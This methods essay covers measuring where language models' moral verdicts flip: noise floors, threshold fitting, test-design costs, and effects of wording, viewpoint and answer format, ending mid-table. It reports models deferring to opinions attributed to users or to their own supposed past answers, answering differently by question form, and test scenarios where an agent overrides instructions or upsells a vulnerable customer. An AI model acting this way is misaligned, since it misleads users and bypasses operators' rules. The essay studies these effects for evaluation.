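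If a verdict rate r comes from n independent runs, its standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n). At a rate of one half with 100 runs, the standard error is five percentage points, and a 95 percent interval extends about ten points either way. So if the illustrative warn rate of 45 percent at severity level 3 (broken bones) came from 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 55 percent. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

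Four measures summarise the rates. In the table, r(x) is the warn rate for a case x and r(v) is the rate for its variant v. The values come from the illustrative severity table, where the warn rates at levels 1 to 5 are 2, 8, 45, 90 and 98 percent.

| Measure | Definition | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Change in verdict rate | r(v) − r(x) | 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45 from level 3 to level 4 |
| Average marginal component effect | Σ π(c) × [r(b, c) − r(a, c)], where a dimension moves from level a to level b, c is a combination of all the other features, and π(c) is its share of cases | 0.375 in the example below |
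| Flip rate | Share of case–variant pairs in which r(x) and r(v) lie on opposite sides of one half | 2 of 4 when level 3 is compared with the other levels |
| Boundary mass | Share of cases in which r(x) lies within a distance δ of one half | 1 of 5 with δ = 0.1 |

The average marginal component effect comes from survey research. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability of a choice when one attribute changes, with the others held fixed and then averaged over their joint distribution. Suppose that raising the severity from level 3 to level 4 moves the warn rate from 45 to 90 percent under an ordinary promise, but only from 10 to 40 percent under a solemn one (again, illustrative figures). If the two promises are equally common, the effect is (0.45 + 0.30)/2 = 0.375. If nine cases in ten involve an ordinary promise, it is 0.435.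 The effect differs for the same model because the mix of cases differs, so the mix should be reported with the effect. The average also hides an interaction, in that the verdict flips under the ordinary promise but not under the solemn one.

Flip rates depend on the starting point. Two of the other four levels have a different majority verdict from level 3, while three differ from level 4. Flip rates also depend on how many cases start close to one half, where a small change can flip the verdict. This is why Sauter and Schirmer report boundary mass next to the flip rate. A model with a high flip rate and a high boundary mass may simply lack firm verdicts, whereas frequent flips from firm starting points suggest that the added context had a substantial effect. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that unstable verdicts are concentrated in cases that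 started near the boundary.

Noise alone produces some flips. If the true warn rate for a level 3 prompt is 45 percent, two batches of 100 runs would produce opposite majorities about one time in five. A tester can measure this by running the seed case twice and treating the second batch as if it were a variant.

### Estimating the threshold

The simplest way to estimate the flip point is to draw a straight line between the results at the levels on either side of it. In the running example, the line rises from 45% at level 3 to 90% at level 4, so it crosses 50% at 3 + (50 − 45)/(90 − 45), or about 3.11.

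This uses only two of the five rates. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, uses all of them:

r(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − t)/w))

Here s is the severity, t is the threshold and w is the width, which describes how gradually the warn rate rises. The rate is 50 percent at s = t and about 73 percent one width higher. The tester chooses the t and w that make the observed answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. For the illustrative figures, this gives t = 3.07 and w = 0.46. The fitted rates are 1, 9, 46, 88 and 98 percent, all within two percentage points of the originals. At this width, the warn rate rises from 25 to 75 percent over about one level.

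Both methods put the flip near 3.1, an injury slightly worse than broken bones. The decimal is hard to interpret because the tester assigned the severity numbers to a list of injuries, and the step from a bruise to a beating may not equal the step from broken bones to permanent disability. If the tester added another injury and renumbered the list, the threshold would change even though the model hadn't. Dimensions with natural units, such as the number of people in danger or the days left before the client acts, avoid this problem.

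The tester can estimate the threshold's uncertainty with the bootstrap, which involves drawing a new sample of the same size from the recorded answers, allowing repeats, and fitting the curve again, at least a thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the resulting thresholds forms an interval. With 100 runs per level, the interval in the running example would extend from roughly 2.9 to 3.2. It includes 3, so the tester could not be sure that broken bones fall on the silence side of the threshold. Resampling answers captures only the randomness of the runs. If the tester has written several sets of variants in different wording, resampling the sets as well will usually widen the interval, which then reflects the uncertainty more fully because it also includes the effect of wording.

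Some fitted curves don't give a reliable threshold. If a model never warned at levels 1 to 3 and always warned at levels 4 and 5, any steep enough curve would fit, and the threshold could be anywhere between 3 and 4. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which fits logistic curves to models' moral verdicts, flags fits with problems of this kind and treats the weakest as evidence only of an effect's direction, not its size. If the warn rate stays below one half even at the last level, a death threat, the map entry should be "no flip in this range", because any threshold beyond that level would be a guess.

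Researchers who study perception often add lapse rates to the curve, as in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026). These allow for answers that have nothing to do with the stimulus. A language model might recommend silence in 5 percent of runs however grave the threat is, and a curve forced to reach 100 percent would then bend to fit those runs and could misplace the threshold. The fuller curve is

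r(s) = g + (1 − g − h) / (1 + exp(−(s − t)/w))

where g is the lowest rate the curve can reach and 1 − h the highest. Unless g and h are equal, the rate at t is no longer one half, so the tester has to calculate where the curve crosses. Five levels are also too few to pin down four unknowns. The simulation in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* used 19.

### What the designs cost

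The counsellor's case has four dimensions so far. Suppose the tester adds a fifth, how soon the client means to act, and gives each dimension five levels. A cell is one combination of levels, and the tester runs each cell 100 times.

| Design | Cells | Runs | What it can locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension at a time | 21 | 2,100 | One threshold per dimension, around the seed case |
| Every pair of dimensions crossed | 181 | 18,100 | How each threshold moves as one other dimension changes |
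| All five dimensions crossed | 3,125 | 312,500 | Every flip among the chosen levels |

The first design needs the seed case and four other levels on each of five dimensions, which makes 1 + 5 × 4 = 21 cells. The last needs every combination of levels, which makes 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125 cells. Researchers do run designs of that size. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested whether hints sway models' answers, using 36 conditions per question and collecting 972,000 responses from nine models. But most of the 3,125 cells would be unnecessary in a boundary map, since many of those versions of the counsellor's case lie far from any flip.

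The tester could estimate averages more precisely by using the same 2,100 runs on 2,100 randomly drawn combinations, one run each. About 420 runs would fall at each severity level, so the standard error of the average difference between two levels would be at most 3.5 points, compared with up to 7.1 points when varying one dimension at a time with 100 runs per cell. But the random design gets only one answer from most of the cells it visits, so it can estimate an average marginal component effect well and still not show whether the verdict flips in a particular case.

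Bisection saves runs when the aim is to find a single threshold. The tester runs the two ends of the dimension and, if their majority verdicts differ, tests the middle. The flip must lie in the half whose ends have different verdicts, so the tester splits that half next, and repeats this until the flip lies between two adjacent levels. With 33 levels, bisection needs only seven cells (the two ends and five midpoints), but with five levels it needs four, a saving of just one.

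Bisection works only if the verdict flips exactly once. Suppose a model recommends silence at levels 1 and 4 and a warning at levels 2, 3 and 5, perhaps treating level 4 as grave enough to leave to the police. Bisection tests levels 1 and 5, then 3, then 2, and reports one flip between levels 1 and 2. It never tests level 4, so it misses the other two flips. If the verdicts at the two ends had matched, bisection would not have started, even if the verdict flipped in between.

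*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a contest for programs that detect machine-written text, used a similar search to find the cut-off score at which each detector would wrongly flag 5 percent of human texts. The organisers moved the cut-off in steps, halved the step and turned back whenever they overshot, and stopped once they were within 0.05 percentage points of the target or had made 50 attempts. The search was safe because raising a cut-off can never increase the number of texts above it, but a language model's warn rate may reverse direction as a case is varied.

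Noise can also misdirect the search. If chance gives level 3 a majority for warning, bisection then searches only the lower levels. A coarse pass over all five levels, followed by new variants around each apparent flip, takes slightly more testing but protects against both errors. Adaptive methods from perception research choose each new test using all the results so far. *ALINE* (2025), one such system, concentrates its tests near the estimated threshold when the aim is to find the threshold and slope.

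### Contrast sets, vignette surveys and adversarial search

Three older methods also change a text and check how the answer changes. The most similar to boundary mapping is the contrast set. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that test builders take some of their items and make small changes that usually alter the correct answer. One item states that two similar chow dogs are face to face in a picture, which is true. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes it false. A model passes a contrast set only if it gets every item right, a standard they call contrast consistency. They made contrast sets for ten existing tests, and models scored up to 25 percent lower on them than on the originals. About a week of one person's work produced roughly 1,000 items, though the effort varied greatly.

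Contrast sets need a correct answer for every item, and the counsellor's case has no agreed answer around level 3, where the map is most informative. Gardner and colleagues also point out that a contrast set can only reveal failures. A model that passes may still go wrong on a nearby case that nobody wrote, and a boundary map has the same limitation between its levels. Small changes to existing tests are still useful when each trial is slow. *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies* (Anwar, Gupta and Thomason, 2025) recommends them for physical robots as a more informative alternative to a small batch of unrelated demonstrations.

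A factorial vignette survey asks people to judge short descriptions whose features the researcher varies independently, often at random. A conjoint experiment varies features in the same way but asks people to choose between options. The best-known moral example is the Moral Machine, in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. It collected 39.61 million choices from 2.3 million participants, according to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026). An average marginal component effect of 0.49 for sparing the younger person means that people were 49 percentage points more likely to choose the younger person than the older one. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the design to language models, using 10,000 scenarios that varied nine factors. It tested models that reason before answering on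 only the first 5,000 scenarios because they took so long.

These designs measure how strongly each feature affects the answer on average. The figure of 0.49 does not show how large an age gap changes a choice, because the scenarios contrast young with old and have no steps in between. A boundary map also varies features independently, but it adds ordered levels and enough runs per cell to identify the majority answer in each.

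Adversarial search looks for a change that alters the model's answer when the correct answer stays the same. Gardner and colleagues call this almost the opposite of a contrast set. In the counsellor's case, it might try hundreds of client names until one flipped the verdict. A successful search proves that an arbitrary flip exists, but it doesn't show how often ordinary prompts would produce one, because it keeps only the successes.

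Gardner and colleagues advise against writing test items with a model in the loop, because the items drift towards that model's peculiarities. The same caution applies to bisection, which uses a model's answers to decide what to test next. The levels it tests crowd around that model's threshold and may be far from another's. To compare two models, a tester should first run both on the same fixed levels, and only then refine each threshold separately.

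## Flips caused by wording, viewpoint and answer format

A severity threshold is of little use unless severity caused the verdict to change. Suppose a model's warn rate at level 3 (broken bones) is 62 percent when the tester asks whether the counsellor should warn the target, and 31 percent when the tester asks whether the counsellor should keep silent. The verdict flips below level 3 with the first question and above it with the second. Both maps record the answers correctly, but someone who saw only one would mistake the effect of the question's wording for the weight the model gives to the injury.

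The tester therefore needs to know how much the verdict varies when nothing morally important has changed. Measuring this requires both repeating the identical prompt and changing the wording, the narrator and the required answer format.

### Subtracting the noise floor

A case's noise floor can be calculated from its verdict rate. If the warn rate is r, two runs of the identical prompt disagree with probability 2r(1 − r), because either run may be the one that ends in "warn". With the illustrative rates from the severity table, this probability is 49.5 percent at level 3 and about 4 percent at level 5 (death). The floor is highest near the threshold, where the map matters most, so one average for the whole model understates it there.

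*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) measured the floor for a language model that judges other models' answers. An unchanged rerun altered 21.2 percent of the individual outcomes, but the overall score moved by only about a point because the changes largely cancelled out. When the judge was asked for only a label, the share of altered outcomes was 28.2 percentage points higher than in the rerun. The paper recommends repeating both the original and the changed setup, since each has its own floor.

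If the case has a warn rate of r and its variant a rate of v, single runs of the two disagree with probability r(1 − v) + v(1 − r). Subtracting the average of the two floors leaves exactly (r − v)². For the two questions about the counsellor, the disagreement is 54.6 percent and the average floor is 45.0 percent, which leaves 9.6 percent, or 0.31 squared. Subtracting only the first question's floor would leave 7.4 percent, so both floors matter. Even 9.6 percent looks small for a change that halved the warn rate, so a tester with many runs per prompt should compare the rates directly. Subtraction is mainly useful for studies that ran each prompt once.

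Reruns miss the variation that comes from phrasing, which can be much larger. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models called software tools correctly. Rewording the prompts without changing their meaning produced a typical spread 11 to 58 times as large as rerunning them did. Haonan Huang found a similar imbalance in moral ratings in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. Randomness between runs made up a median of only 9.8 percent of the variation across logically equivalent questions. Adding more dilemmas does not shrink this kind of error, according to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026). A boundary map therefore needs a second noise floor for wording, which the tester can estimate from the sets of reworded variants.

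A model's verdict can also change with the date of the test. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o the same question about the trolley problem in two sessions nine days apart. The share of "yes" answers fell from 30 to 14 percent, although the model's version number had not changed. If a tester runs the original case one week and its variants the next, this drift will look like an effect of the variants. Running them all in shuffled order over the same period avoids the problem.

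### Retelling Reddit dilemmas

The largest test of narration so far appears in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, published in March 2026. Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts made in early 2025 on a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 variants of each post, and four other models gave 129,156 judgments on them. A model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

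In this study, a flip is a verdict on a variant that differs from the model's most common verdict in three runs of the original case. Each variant ran only once, so its verdict is a single answer rather than the most common of several.

| Model | Surface edits | Viewpoint changes | Persuasion cues | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
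| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

The surface edits removed a sentence, or changed or added a trivial detail, such as a remark that the weather was unusually warm. They flipped 7.5 percent of verdicts, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva place within the noise floor. The average is within the floor, but GPT-4.1's flip rate was nearly twice its own floor. The floor is also too high for this comparison, because it counts every dilemma on which the three original runs were not unanimous, whereas a flip requires one new run to differ from the majority of those three. With two possible verdicts, chance would produce a flip only a third to two thirds as often as it would produce a split among the original runs. A fairer floor would be roughly 3 to 6 percent, so surface edits probably have a small effect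 beyond noise. Libert and colleagues changed names, formatting and wording separately in their insider-trading test and found that each kind of change affected verdicts.

Viewpoint changes flipped 24.3 percent of verdicts, well above any plausible floor, but this category combines two rewrites. One told the story in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person", and flipped 27.3 percent. The other, which flipped 21.3 percent, kept the first person but replaced the forum's slang. For example, "AITA" (short for "Am I the asshole?") became "Am I at fault" in the question "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" The models also received different instructions and answer labels for each format. Much of what the study calls sensitivity to viewpoint may therefore be sensitivity to the forum's vocabulary, or to the difference between being at fault and being an asshole.

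The persuasion cues added a sentence meant to push blame one way. In one post, the narrator says that for three years he has watched caffeine bring on his girlfriend's severe anxiety. She asks for Earl Grey, he questions her choice, and she feels judged. Three of the four models found no one at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. The variant replaced the narrator's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three models switched from blaming no one to blaming him, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic". Across all the posts, this kind of self-defence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. Adding that other people thought the narrator was wrong raised it by 4.3 points.

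The tea dilemma began with a verdict that no one was at fault, the kind that flipped most often. Variants changed it 54.0 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent when a model had blamed only the other party. (The paper's discussion of the tea example gives 30.2 percent instead of 54.0, but still ranks the no-fault verdict as the most fragile.) No-fault cases tend to lie near a boundary, where unstable verdicts are concentrated.

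Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then varied the instructions on a sample of 1,200 texts. The model gave its verdict before its explanation, gave the explanation first, or received the same instructions in the system message, a separate field that developers use to set a model's task. Verdicts under these three protocols agreed with one another in only 67.6 percent of cases. They conclude that protocol matters more than content, but their sample contained a larger share of fragile cases than the full collection. The sample had equal numbers of the four main verdicts, while 55.6 percent of verdicts in the full collection blamed the other party, the most stable outcome.

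Removing the instructions changed 55 percent of verdicts on the unedited posts. Across the sample, the share of cases in which models blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent, and models often gave advice without assigning blame. Another model sorted these free replies into verdicts. In a small check, it matched two human raters only 47.5 and 55.9 percent of the time, so some of the apparent flips are sorting errors.

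The exact rates may not apply to the newer versions of these four models. Reasoning before answering did not eliminate the flips in models of that period. In a follow-up with o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and two other reasoning models, 19.4 percent of verdicts flipped.

### The pull of a word, a position and an affirmative verdict

Huang tested more recent models in July 2026 and separated effects that most studies measure together. The experiment ran 1.35 million trials, using 20 dilemmas and ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with different reasoning settings. In each dilemma, one option broke a moral rule or caused harm for a greater good, and the other followed the rule. The text of each dilemma stayed the same, and only the question after it changed.

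In a yes-or-no question, the answer "yes" is a particular word, appears at a certain position in the list of options, and affirms what the question proposes. Any of these may make a model more likely to choose it, regardless of the dilemma.

Suppose the tester asks "Do you approve of warning the target?" in some runs and "Do you oppose warning the target?" in others. A model that favours a warning should answer yes to the first and no to the second. Let p₊ be the warn rate when "yes" means warn and p₋ the warn rate when "no" means warn. A bias towards either word raises one rate and lowers the other, so their average estimates the model's leaning and the difference p₊ − p₋ measures the bias.

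If "yes" always comes first, that difference combines the effect of the word with the effect of its position. Huang therefore repeated both questions with "no" first. If the difference were −0.50 with "yes" first and −0.30 with "no" first (illustrative figures), the effect of the word would be the average, −0.40, a bias towards "no". The effect of position would be half the gap between the two figures, −0.10, a bias towards the last option.

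The word "yes" still means the affirmative verdict, so the next step replaced "yes" and "no" with letters. The prompt told the model to answer "A" for yes and "B" for no, or the reverse, and the order and the verb varied independently. Any preference that remains across all these variations is a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes. The table gives the results for two models with reasoning turned off.

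| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between "approve" and "oppose" questions, "yes" first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Pull of the word (positive is towards "yes") | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Pull of position (positive is towards the first option) | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Pull of the affirmative verdict | +0.04 | +0.42 |

A tester who only asked the opposite question would reject Sonnet 4.5 and pass GPT-5.6-Luna, even though Luna had the strongest tendency to affirm of any model tested. The yes-or-no format can hide this tendency if the model also tends to avoid the word "yes", because the two tendencies cancel out.

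When Huang rewrote the whole question to propose the opposite action, instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", Luna's pull shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, and the intervals included zero. Luna may be reacting to those two verbs rather than affirming questions in general.

These pulls matter most near a boundary, as Huang's formula makes clear:

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

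Here θ is the model's stance on a dilemma, which Huang estimated from ratings on numerical scales, without asking yes-or-no questions. The curve is the S-shaped one already fitted to severity, with θ in place of the distance from the threshold and s as the width. Susceptibility, m, is how far the form of the question shifts this curve sideways.

The illustrative severity curve had a threshold of 3.07 and a width of 0.46. If the form of the question shifts the threshold by 0.3 levels either way, the warn rates at level 3 are 62 and 31 percent, as in the two questions about the counsellor. At level 5 they are 99 and 97 percent. The same shift changes the rate by 31 points near the threshold and by two points far from it, so testing the format on a death threat would have missed the problem.

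For the same reason, a small average bias can be misleading. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had almost no susceptibility to the word, and 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were close calls for it, so a pull would probably have shown up. Gemini 3 Flash also looked unbiased on average, but only three dilemmas were close calls for it. According to the fitted curves, its result came from a pull towards "no" and an opposing pull towards the first option.

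In the severity example, the threshold was 2.77 with one question form and 3.37 with the other. If a tester used one form for the ordinary promise and the other for the solemn promise, a gap of 0.6 levels between the promises could come entirely from the question form. Using both forms for both promises removes this confound if the form has about the same effect under each promise.

Reasoning reduced some pulls but didn't remove them. It moved Sonnet 4.5's overall difference 0.70 closer to zero, and at high effort it reduced Luna's pull towards affirmation from 0.42 to 0.22. All 23 combinations of model and setting still had at least one measurable pull, and results did not improve steadily from older to newer models. The panel includes Claude Opus 5 but predates Claude Haiku 5.5, so it can't show whether models released since October 2026 have the same weakness.

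### Letting the model answer in its own words

Huang also removed the answer options, so that no "yes", letter or list in the prompt could influence the answer. The model wrote in free text what it would do, and a second model recorded which of the two courses it had chosen, or that it had not committed to either. Because the second model could make mistakes, judges from two model families each recorded the answers. They agreed on 99.3 percent and never recorded opposite choices. The results also correlated closely with the ratings, with a median of 0.87.

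Free replies were sorted less well in the Reddit study than in Huang's, probably because the tasks differed. Huang's prompts required a decision, and the transcriber had two courses to choose from. The Reddit prompt contained only the post, and the sorter had to distinguish five verdicts in replies that often gave none. Free text works for a boundary map if the model is asked for a decision.

However, it does not settle what the model should be deciding. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) tested models on allocating medical care between two patients. A caregiving role changed how often GPT-5-mini chose one of the patients by 81 percentage points when it compared them side by side, but by 2.5 points when it assessed each separately. DeepSeek V4 Flash showed no such drop. A hospital could use a model either way, so neither format is neutral, and a map made in one may not hold in the other.

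### Labels, distractors and rephrased questions

Changing only the labels on the options can reverse a model's answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, used self-driving-car dilemmas modelled on the Moral Machine. Replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed 19.8 percent of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B, the steadiest of the four models they tested this way. It gave the same answer to all 16 versions of the prompt in only 12.61 percent of cases. This is a strict measure, because one different answer in 16 counts as a failure. Some answers would also have changed without any relabelling at the temperature they used, and the models are several generations old.

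Oh and Demberg's more lasting finding is that such effects can pass for moral preferences. In the dataset of an earlier study, the option that spared more people was "Case 1" in 6,256 scenarios and "Case 2" in 2,086, so a model that simply favoured "Case 1" would have appeared to prefer saving more lives. The same could happen in the counsellor's case if "warn" were always the first option.

Irrelevant text can also shift a verdict. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short passages about things like a foul smell or a pleasant picnic before moral questions, leaving out events serious enough to excuse someone from a duty. In dilemmas with a clear right answer, unpleasant passages lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing it by an average of 30 percentage points. But compared with neutral passages, unpleasant ones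 lowered this probability by at most nine points in any model, so most of Llama's drop came from adding any passage at all. On a different set of questions, Gemma 3 4B reacted to the unpleasantness itself. Three of the four models were small, and the effects were weaker in GPT-4.1. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made two of them worse.

Rephrasing the question had the largest effect in Himmelreich's study, which replicated earlier work on whether reasoning makes models more likely to endorse sacrificing one person to save several. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop a runaway trolley is to push someone in front of it. GPT-4o-mini's answer was yes in 0 to 7 percent of runs under three versions with the question "Should I push?", and in 92 percent when the question was whether pushing is morally permissible. GPT-4o's answer was never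 yes under any of the four versions. For the reasoning model o3-mini, the share of yes answers rose from 2 percent when the prompt only named the dilemma to 71 percent when the prompt described it.

Not all of these flips are arbitrary. An act can be permissible without being what someone should do, so a person could consistently answer no to one question and yes to the other. For o3-mini, most of the change was from refusals to verdicts, because it refused to answer 86 percent of the time under the original prompt and never under the description. A map that counted refusals as "no" would have wrongly shown a moral reversal.

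People's moral judgments also shift with order and wording. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes it as unsettled whether these effects are larger in models. For the yes-or-no bias, earlier research that Huang cites found far greater inconsistencies in models than in people.

### Whether viewpoint carries moral information

Treating viewpoint as irrelevant is open to a serious objection. Someone who asks "Was I wrong?" has chosen which facts to report and may have left out the damaging ones, so a careful judge would discount the story. A neutral third-person account presents the same events as established, and this difference in evidence may justify a different verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept part of this objection, noting that their rewrites may change how deliberate an act seems or how socially distant the people appear.

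The objection does apply to the third-person rewrites, but if the models had been discounting a biased narrator, neutral narration should have made the complaints against the other party more believable and increased blame for that person. Instead, verdicts against either party alone became less common, and verdicts that blamed everyone or no one became more common. The objection also doesn't explain the first-person rewrites, in which the narrator still told the story and 21.3 percent of verdicts flipped.

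Another test describes the same conflict in the first person from each party's side. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), the original model sided with the narrator both times in 45.3 percent of cases. Further training cut the flips caused by option order from 14.3 to 6.6 percent, but the model still sided with both narrators in 44.0 percent of cases. A model can therefore pass a test of option order and still favour the narrator.

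Persuasion cues vary in how relevant they are to the verdict. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" describes earlier behaviour, which can affect how much blame the narrator deserves. Friends' opinions are also evidence, though weaker. The flip in the tea dilemma is harder to defend, because the narrator's confidence came after the event and did not change how he had treated his girlfriend. His confidence might suggest that he would question her again, but it does not show whether he had been wrong to do so.

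Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave models a position on a moral dilemma that the models had not favoured and varied only whom the prompt credited with it. GPT-4o came to prefer the position in 91 percent of trials when the prompt called it the model's own previous answer, 44 percent when it was the user's and 17 percent when it was another AI's. The invented history gave GPT-4o no new reason to accept the position, although the source of an opinion can be a reason to trust it. The effect was much weaker in newer models. When told that the position was their own previous answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted it in 19 percent of trials and GPT-5.4 in 12 percent.

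The objection does not apply to changes in the order of the options, their labels or the position of the instructions, because none of these gives the model information about the people in the dilemma. It also does not apply to swapping "approve" and "oppose", provided the tester reverses the scoring. Asking for an explanation first may improve a verdict by giving the model room to reason, but it adds no facts about the case.

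More closely matched rewrites can separate the effect of viewpoint from that of credibility. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) turned Reddit posts into third-person accounts that kept every material fact and could still present the story as what "Person A claims". It then compared only who was judged at fault, ignoring differences in tone. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) uses pairs of second-person and third-person scenarios with the same facts in the same order and lengths within 15 percent of each other. In the counsellor's case, the tester could compare "I am a counsellor, and a client told me he means to hurt someone" with "A counsellor reports that a client told her he means to hurt someone." Both are one person's testimony, so distrust of the teller would not explain a flip between them.

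The model's own role may matter even with such controls. *ABHBench* (2026) had models decide whether an android should shoot, with the model acting as either the android or an outside observer. Changing only the perspective altered their decisions, and the paper concludes that third-person results cannot substitute for first-person behaviour. A map of how a model advises counsellors may therefore not predict what the model would do if the client made the threat to it directly.

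## Flips along a graded scale

Once a tester has controlled for wording, viewpoint and answer format, the next step is to examine how the verdict rate varies along the scale. Monotonicity means that the rate never reverses direction as the dimension increases. Decisiveness is how far the rate lies from one half. The illustrative warn rates in the counsellor's case (2, 8, 45, 90 and 98 percent) are monotone, because they never fall as the threatened injury gets worse. They are decisive at both ends of the scale but not at level 3 (broken bones).

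### Why a verdict may flip once but not flip back

A model might recommend silence when the client threatens a beating, a warning when he threatens broken bones, and silence again when he threatens a permanent disability. The change to a warning has an obvious defence, since at some point an injury becomes bad enough to justify breaking a promise. The change back to silence has no such defence, because a permanent disability is at least as strong a reason to warn as broken bones, and the promise is no more binding than before.

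This argument works only if the scale measures one thing. A nurse deciding whether to give a drug at rising doses should say no, then yes, then no again, because a dose can be too weak or too strong. The dose is one number, but it affects both the benefit and the danger. Libert and colleagues therefore require monotonicity only along a single dimension whose values share a common measure. When a scale mixes two values, people disagree about how much of one to give up for the other, and a reversal might be defensible.

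The rest of the case must also stay fixed, including any facts the model infers. For example, if a threat of permanent disability led the model to assume that the police already knew, staying silent about that threat could make sense.

When both conditions hold, monotonicity amounts to consistency along one dimension. This is a weak requirement, because even a model that warns about bruises but not about murder would meet it.

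### Nine models in three workplace dilemmas

In September 2026 Libert and colleagues published the most direct test so far of how agents' verdicts vary along a scale. They wrote three scenarios in which a language model works as an automated agent and both acting and holding back are defensible.

| Scenario | Action that counts as the verdict | What rises over five levels |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical spill | Entering a code to stop a leak, which an engineer requests but the agent's instructions forbid without a manager's approval | Harm, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school |
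| Upsell | Recommending a dearer smart-home plan to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one because of the cost | Extra price, from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension |
| Data policy | Telling a financial firm's prospective customer how it handles data, when the instructions prefer a link to the policy | Sensitivity of the data, from a name and email address to medical records |

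Each scenario has five paraphrases at each of the five levels, and the numbers in the text stay the same across paraphrases. The team ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times at temperature 0.7. They also wrote versions that resolve the dilemma, so that everyone affected wants the same option and the relevant authority permits it. In the spill scenario, for example, a manager approves the intervention. They ran each scenario's 50 resolved combinations 20 times each, which brought the total across all scenarios to 10,500 runs per model.

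Four measures summarise the results. In the table, p is the verdict rate at one level, averaged over the five paraphrases.

| Measure | What it captures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Whether paraphrases at the same level agree | 1 − √(average over levels of V/0.30), where V is the variance between paraphrases beyond what chance explains |
| Monotonicity | Whether the rate doubles back along the scale | Net movement ÷ total movement, after a correction for noise |
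| Decisiveness | How far the rate lies from one half | 1 − 4 × average of p(1 − p) over levels |
| Pareto viability | Whether the model picks the option that everyone favours in the resolved versions | 2c − 1, where c is the share of runs that pick it |

As an example of how stability is calculated, suppose that five wordings of the counsellor's level 3 give warn rates of 25, 35, 45, 55 and 65 percent. Their variance is 0.025. With 100 runs per wording, chance would account for about 0.0025 of that, leaving 0.0225. This is divided by 0.30, the largest variance that five rates can have, and averaged over the five levels. If the wordings agree perfectly at the other four levels, stability is 1 − √(0.0225/(5 × 0.30)), or 0.88, so a 40-point spread at one level lowers the score only from 1 to 0.88.

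Monotonicity is the net change in the warn rate divided by its total movement. If the warn rates are, for illustration, 10, 60, 30, 80 and 95 percent, the rate rises by 50 points, falls by 30, then rises by 50 and 15, a total movement of 145 points. The net change from the first level to the last is 85 points, so the ratio is 85/145, or 0.59. A rise with no reversals would give 1.

The noise correction accounts for sampling variation, which occurs even when a model's true rate is constant. With 500 runs per level, chance would add an average of about 7 points of doubling back. Subtracting these from the total gives 85/138, or 0.62. A model that doubles back by no more than the chance average scores 1. But a model with a constant rate will exceed that average a little under half the time, and its score can then fall well below 1. A low score on a nearly flat line is therefore weak evidence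 of a real reversal.

The score is also based on how far the rates move, not on how often the verdict flips. With rates of 10, 52, 48, 52 and 95 percent, the verdict flips three times, but the score is almost 1 after the correction. With rates of 60, 90, 60, 90 and 60 percent, the verdict never flips, but the score is 0. A boundary map should therefore list the flips as well as the score.

For a single wording, decisiveness is 1 minus twice the average noise floor, 2r(1 − r). In the running example, p(1 − p) averages 0.090 over the five levels, so the noise floor averages 0.18 and decisiveness is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The zigzag rates give a decisiveness of 0.40.

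The overall score for a scenario is the fourth root of the product of the four measures, where a negative Pareto viability counts as zero. A zero on any measure therefore makes the overall score zero.

### Steady averages and unstable wordings

The table shows the overall scores that Libert and colleagues report. The last column gives the largest gap between paraphrases at any one level of any scenario.

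| Model | Spill | Data policy | Upsell | Average | Largest paraphrase gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 |
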